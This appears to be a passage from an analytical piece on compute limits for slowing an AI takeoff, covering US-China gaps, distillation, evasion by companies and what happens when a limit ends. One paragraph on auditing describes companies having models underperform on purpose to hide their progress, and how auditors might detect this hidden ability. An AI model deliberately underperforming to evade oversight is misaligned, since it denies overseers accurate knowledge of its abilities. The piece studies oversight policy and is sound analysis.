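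How much people lose from a slowdown depends on how fast AI would spread without one. Plan A's supporters expect very fast growth even with a slowdown, including a rise in American output of about 50% in 2032. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any realistic scenario has 50% growth in a single year. If he is right, the world would be less prosperous than Plan A's supporters say, with or without a slowdown, so people would also lose less by waiting.

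Another objection is that the danger may never appear, because automating AI research might not speed it up. The Institute for Progress noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which weakens the objection but doesn't settle it.

This uncertainty matters for the choice of policy. In the model, a compute cut multiplies the length of takeoff, so it causes the longest delay when takeoff would have been slow anyway and governments would already have had longer to respond. A waiting period slows progress substantially only when AI is improving quickly, so it better fits the Institute for Progress's criterion that a policy should have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small.

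Some critics think slowing down now would be premature. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* unsympathetically summarizes Maxwell Tabarrok's version of this view, which is that a response to AI's growth would have looked foolish if it had come too early, and that markets can deal with most problems as they arise. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who rules out acting early on an exponential trend can only act too late. He agrees, however, that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

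Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI companies down. The Institute for Progress warns against rules that put careful companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few firms. According to the AI Futures Project, percentages are relatively hard to abuse because they apply to every company equally and violations are fairly clear-cut. Risk assessments are much easier to misuse, since a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased.

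The Institute for Progress still favors preparing to slow down, partly because being unprepared may be worse. If automated research caused a serious accident, voters would demand action, and politicians without a plan might ban new data centers. A ban would slow dangerous research, but it would also take computing power away from everyone else who uses AI.

Other critics object that pacing does too little. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a far more efficient way for AI to learn, using small experiments that no limit on large data centers would affect. In the model, this corresponds to an α close to zero. A tenfold cut in compute would then slow takeoff about 2.8-fold, because companies would still need compute for training, but even this slowdown would disappear if the new method needed very little. The commenter would therefore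 restrict the publication of AI research. The reply was that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether companies' safety claims are true.

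## Evasion, foreign rivals and the end of a compute limit

The sixfold slowdown applies to a company that obeys the limit, cuts its compute for training, experiments and automated researchers by the same factor, and never gets that compute back. A real company would look for better ways to use its remaining compute. Its foreign rivals might face no limit, and the limit would probably end eventually.

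### Moving compute inside the company

After a tenfold cut in compute, a company can still divide its research compute in the same proportions as before. It would change those proportions only to make faster progress, so unless it misjudges, moving compute between training, experiments and automated researchers can only reduce the slowdown.

How much it shrinks depends on how good the old division was. Call training's share of research compute x. On a fixed supply of chips, the long-run rate of progress in the formula is proportional to

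(x^β × (1 − x)^α)^(1/(1+β))

Progress is fastest when the share of research compute used for training is β/(α+β), which is 57% if α is 0.6 and β is 0.8. If a company used 10% for training before the cut and moved to 57% afterward, it would progress 1.7 times as fast as with the old split, and the slowdown would fall from a factor of 6.0 to 3.5. If it started from 20%, the slowdown would fall to 4.6.

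But the best split is the same however much compute a company has. A company already at that split would gain nothing in the long run by changing it after a cut, and any other company could have made the change without one. Companies also seem unlikely to be this far from their best split, so 3.5 is an extreme case. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute budget on final training runs in 2024, but it probably had reasons that the formula leaves out.

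Moving compute from customers to research is a bigger loophole. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research, and a government takes away nine-tenths of its chips. If the company stops serving customers, its research compute falls fivefold instead of tenfold, and takeoff is 3.5 times slower instead of six times slower. If the government took away only half the chips, research wouldn't have to slow down.

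A limit therefore has to apply to research itself, and somebody has to be able to tell research from customer use accurately, because small errors matter a lot. If a company may use 5% of its chips for research and has to serve customers with the other 95%, it can double its research compute by running research on one in 19 of the customer chips and reporting it as customer use, which reduces the slowdown from 6.0 to 3.5.

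Training has become harder to distinguish from inference as training methods have changed. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the chips that generate a model's practice attempts do nearly the same work as chips serving customers, so an auditor would have to know who requested the output and where it went.

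The AI Futures Project proposes putting auditors inside the companies with the same access as a privileged employee, and thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Monitoring the data centers' network traffic would be a more direct check, but it could expose customers' conversations. Governments could also test the models for suspiciously fast progress. Companies might make their models underperform on purpose, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. Even if the models didn't underperform on purpose, the tests would catch only large violations, because the 80% interval for the slowdown runs from 3.5 to 8 and a company that progresses somewhat faster than expected may just have had good ideas.

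### How far behind China is

A limit in one country doesn't bind companies elsewhere. In an essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. According to 80,000 Hours, former White House AI czar David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

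Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Some of this narrowing may come from models that do better on published test questions than on unseen ones. A Norwegian analysis described in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

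These figures all measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. If the US slowed down, the time China needs to reach the current American level would matter more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal if China keeps its pace, but the forward-looking gap is longer if China's pace depends on American progress.

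### The case that a limit would not lose the lead

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down. ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. It calls this practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. One form is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese companies also copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy the same training data months later at a lower price.

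The 13 months come from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, a 16-fold difference is worth about 14 months, so the estimate fits the growth rates in the takeoff models well. The institute also estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap. Saif Khan likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But Khan has written for the Institute for Progress, so this may be the same estimate.

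ChinaTalk concludes that compute limits would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so giving up a large share of compute shortens the lead by less than it seems to. By the same arithmetic, halving American compute would still leave an eightfold advantage, which preserves about ten months of the original 13-month lead. A tenfold cut would leave a 1.6-fold advantage and a lead of only about two months, before counting anything that China copies. The conclusion is therefore much more likely to hold for a modest limit than for a tenfold cut.

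How long the lead lasts also depends on how much China slows down when it has less to copy. The table assumes that China starts seven months behind and shows how long it would take to catch up:

| American progress | China keeps its current pace | China falls to half its current pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 7 months | 14 months |
| 6 times slower | 8 months | 21 months |
| 3.5 times slower | 10 months | 33 months |
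| 2 times slower | 14 months | Never |

The AI Futures Project estimates that the current lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, which is closer to the right-hand column. The table leaves out the possibility that Chinese AI would begin to speed up Chinese research, which would favor China in a long slowdown.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes American companies wait longer before releasing new models. Such a rule changes nothing in the takeoff model, because the companies keep training and can use the models internally. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or widen.

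### The case that it would

The strongest counterevidence is how quickly China has caught up before. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. Moonshot says the improvement came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. If that is true, China would probably slow down less than ChinaTalk expects.

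Chinese companies also differ in how much they copy. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the large technology companies have plenty of their own data and need distillation much less than the startups do. Part of its evidence was that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of exchanging 151 million messages with Claude in three months, which weakens the argument.

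American companies are trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Less distillation should lengthen the American lead, but it also makes China's pace depend less on America's. If China were 13.5 months behind and entirely self-sufficient, and American progress became six times slower, China would catch up in about 16 months. In the table, a China that starts only seven months behind but depends heavily on American models needs 21 months. The difference is well within the error of such a rough calculation, but it means that a larger lead doesn't necessarily allow more time for a slowdown.

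### China's share of compute

The formula for N also gives a comparison that doesn't depend on distillation. A Chinese company with a sixteenth of an American company's research compute would take about 8.6 times as long to go through takeoff from the same starting point. If the American company's compute were cut tenfold, it would still have 1.6 times as much as its rival and would go through takeoff about 1.4 times as fast.

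That advantage wouldn't last if the limit froze American research compute while China kept adding chips. If Chinese compute doubled every year, the two companies would have equal research compute after eight months. A limit set as a share of a growing stock of chips would let American research compute grow too, but it would slow takeoff less.

The 16-fold figure is also uncertain. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) wrote that 12% still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, but that it didn't have a great sense of the number. If China has 12%, the rest of the world combined has only about seven times as much, and a tenfold cut would leave American companies with less research compute than their Chinese rivals. The comparison isn't exact because the 16-fold figure covers leading companies and the 12% figure covers whole countries. But the gap between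 individual companies is also wide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

China could also put most of its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* describes a hypothetical national project with 10% of the world's compute, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. If a limit cut the American company's compute tenfold, it would have at most 2%, and the Chinese project would have at least five times as much. The group had seen no sign of such a project by August 2026. If one appeared, a tenfold American cut would be very hard to justify without Chinese cooperation.

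Much of China's compute depends on American decisions. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites Institute for Progress figures that put remote access to foreign data centers at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at another fifth. The formula implies that losing both would make a Chinese takeoff about 1.6 times slower.

A US Commerce Department rule began to restrict remote access on 19 November 2026. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot's operations says that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Because the large technology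 companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, Mint expects them to cope better than startups such as Moonshot.

Qian doubts that China's other supposed advantages would matter during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Chinese and American companies pretrain on much the same internet data. As for talent, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

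The AI Futures Project thinks American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it, which makes the US lead hard to estimate. If companies slowed down while they improved security, the US could have a larger lead when it matters most. The project would also want the US to speed up again if China got close, so a purely domestic limit might last only about a year.

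### What happens when the limit ends

The formula for N implies a burst of progress when a company gets its compute back, though this is not a published finding.

Under a tenfold cut with an N of 6, the limited company has 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much software efficiency as an unlimited company would have at the same capability. When the limit ends, training throughput returns to its full level. Because g = T × S / E, progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as the default, which is the unlimited company's speed at that capability. The day before, progress was at one sixth of the default speed, so the rate jumps tenfold.

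The burst fades because the company has already found the easier improvements. With β at 0.8, its software now improves at only about two-thirds of the default rate, so its capability soon catches up with its software. The next table uses the earlier example in which an unlimited company gains one order of magnitude a year on constant hardware:

| Capability since the limit ended | Time taken | Time by default | Speed compared with default |
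|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1.7 times |
| Doubled | 2.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 times |
| Up tenfold | 10.4 months | 12 months | 1.01 times |

The limit made the first order of magnitude take more than five and a half years longer, and extra software alone lets the company make up less than two months of that in total. A short limit also leaves less extra software, about 1.3 times the default after one year and 1.5 times after two.

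New chips are a much bigger problem. If the number of chips keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, a company that returns to its old research share after two years has 13 times its original research compute. Progress is at first about 19 times as fast as it would be on the original chips. It then slows but stays about seven times as fast, because the extra chips, unlike the extra software, don't lose their effect.

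Suppose takeoff would last 1.5 years on the chips available at its start, and a government cuts research compute tenfold for the first two years. The limited company completes about a sixth of the takeoff in that time. Very roughly, the whole takeoff looks like this:

| Part of takeoff | No limit, growing chips | Two-year limit, then all chips |
|---|---|---|
| First sixth | 3 months | 24 months |
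| Remaining five-sixths | 8 months | 2 months |
| Total | 11 months | 26 months |

The limit delays the end of takeoff by 15 months, but it also shortens the most dangerous part to a quarter of its length. If chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, the remaining five-sixths would still shrink from about 12 months to six or seven.

### Pauses that backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a related problem. In its model, capability depends on spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each with limited room to grow, and takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability. If a pause holds back software, the world reaches that level through more spending and better hardware, with more of the possible software gains still unused. Automated researchers can then make those gains very quickly.

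The model's main example is an increase in spending, which it predicts would have much the same effect as a software pause. When spending grew three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. In a second version that also included the extra AI researchers a larger training computer can run once training ends, the peak rose from 24 to 52.

According to the post, these numbers are only illustrations. It took 33 hours to write, and some of its inputs were chosen arbitrarily. A commenter objected that the room for growth in spending isn't fixed, because the world makes more AI chips every year. If companies wait to increase their spending, they can make an even bigger jump later.

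A compute cut has the opposite effect, because it leaves the limited company with fewer easy software gains when the limit ends. The danger comes from chips that others are using, or that sit unused, during the limit.

Plan A, which restrains algorithms while the number of chips grows, is more exposed to the problem in the backfire model. If a company reached a given capability with a tenth of the usual software efficiency, the same research effort would improve its software 6.3 times as fast, because so many easy ideas would be left. The company would also have far more chips to find them with. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that compute kept away from AI development is "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapses. Its scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither country can count on keeping the chips. The AI Futures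 Project considers this less important for a domestic limit.

Supporters of pacing can accept all of this and still want the extra time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A explained that the plan assumes the treaty will eventually collapse, and so calls for slowing down only as far as this lets alignment research get ahead of general AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks that even the year or so available to the US alone could reduce the risk substantially if people used it well.

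In the two-year example, there are 21 extra months with early automated researchers but six fewer with much more capable ones. That trade could be worthwhile if safety researchers need time more than they need better AI, or if governments use the delay to secure the models and set up inspections. But the AI Futures Project considers time late in takeoff more valuable, which makes ending a limit abruptly a bad trade.

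A government that was still in control could avoid most of this speed-up by ending the limit in stages. If it first let research compute return only to its original level and reserved the newer chips for serving customers, the last five-sixths of takeoff would take about 14 months instead of two. It would not have that option if the limit ended because an agreement had collapsed or a rival was about to take the lead.
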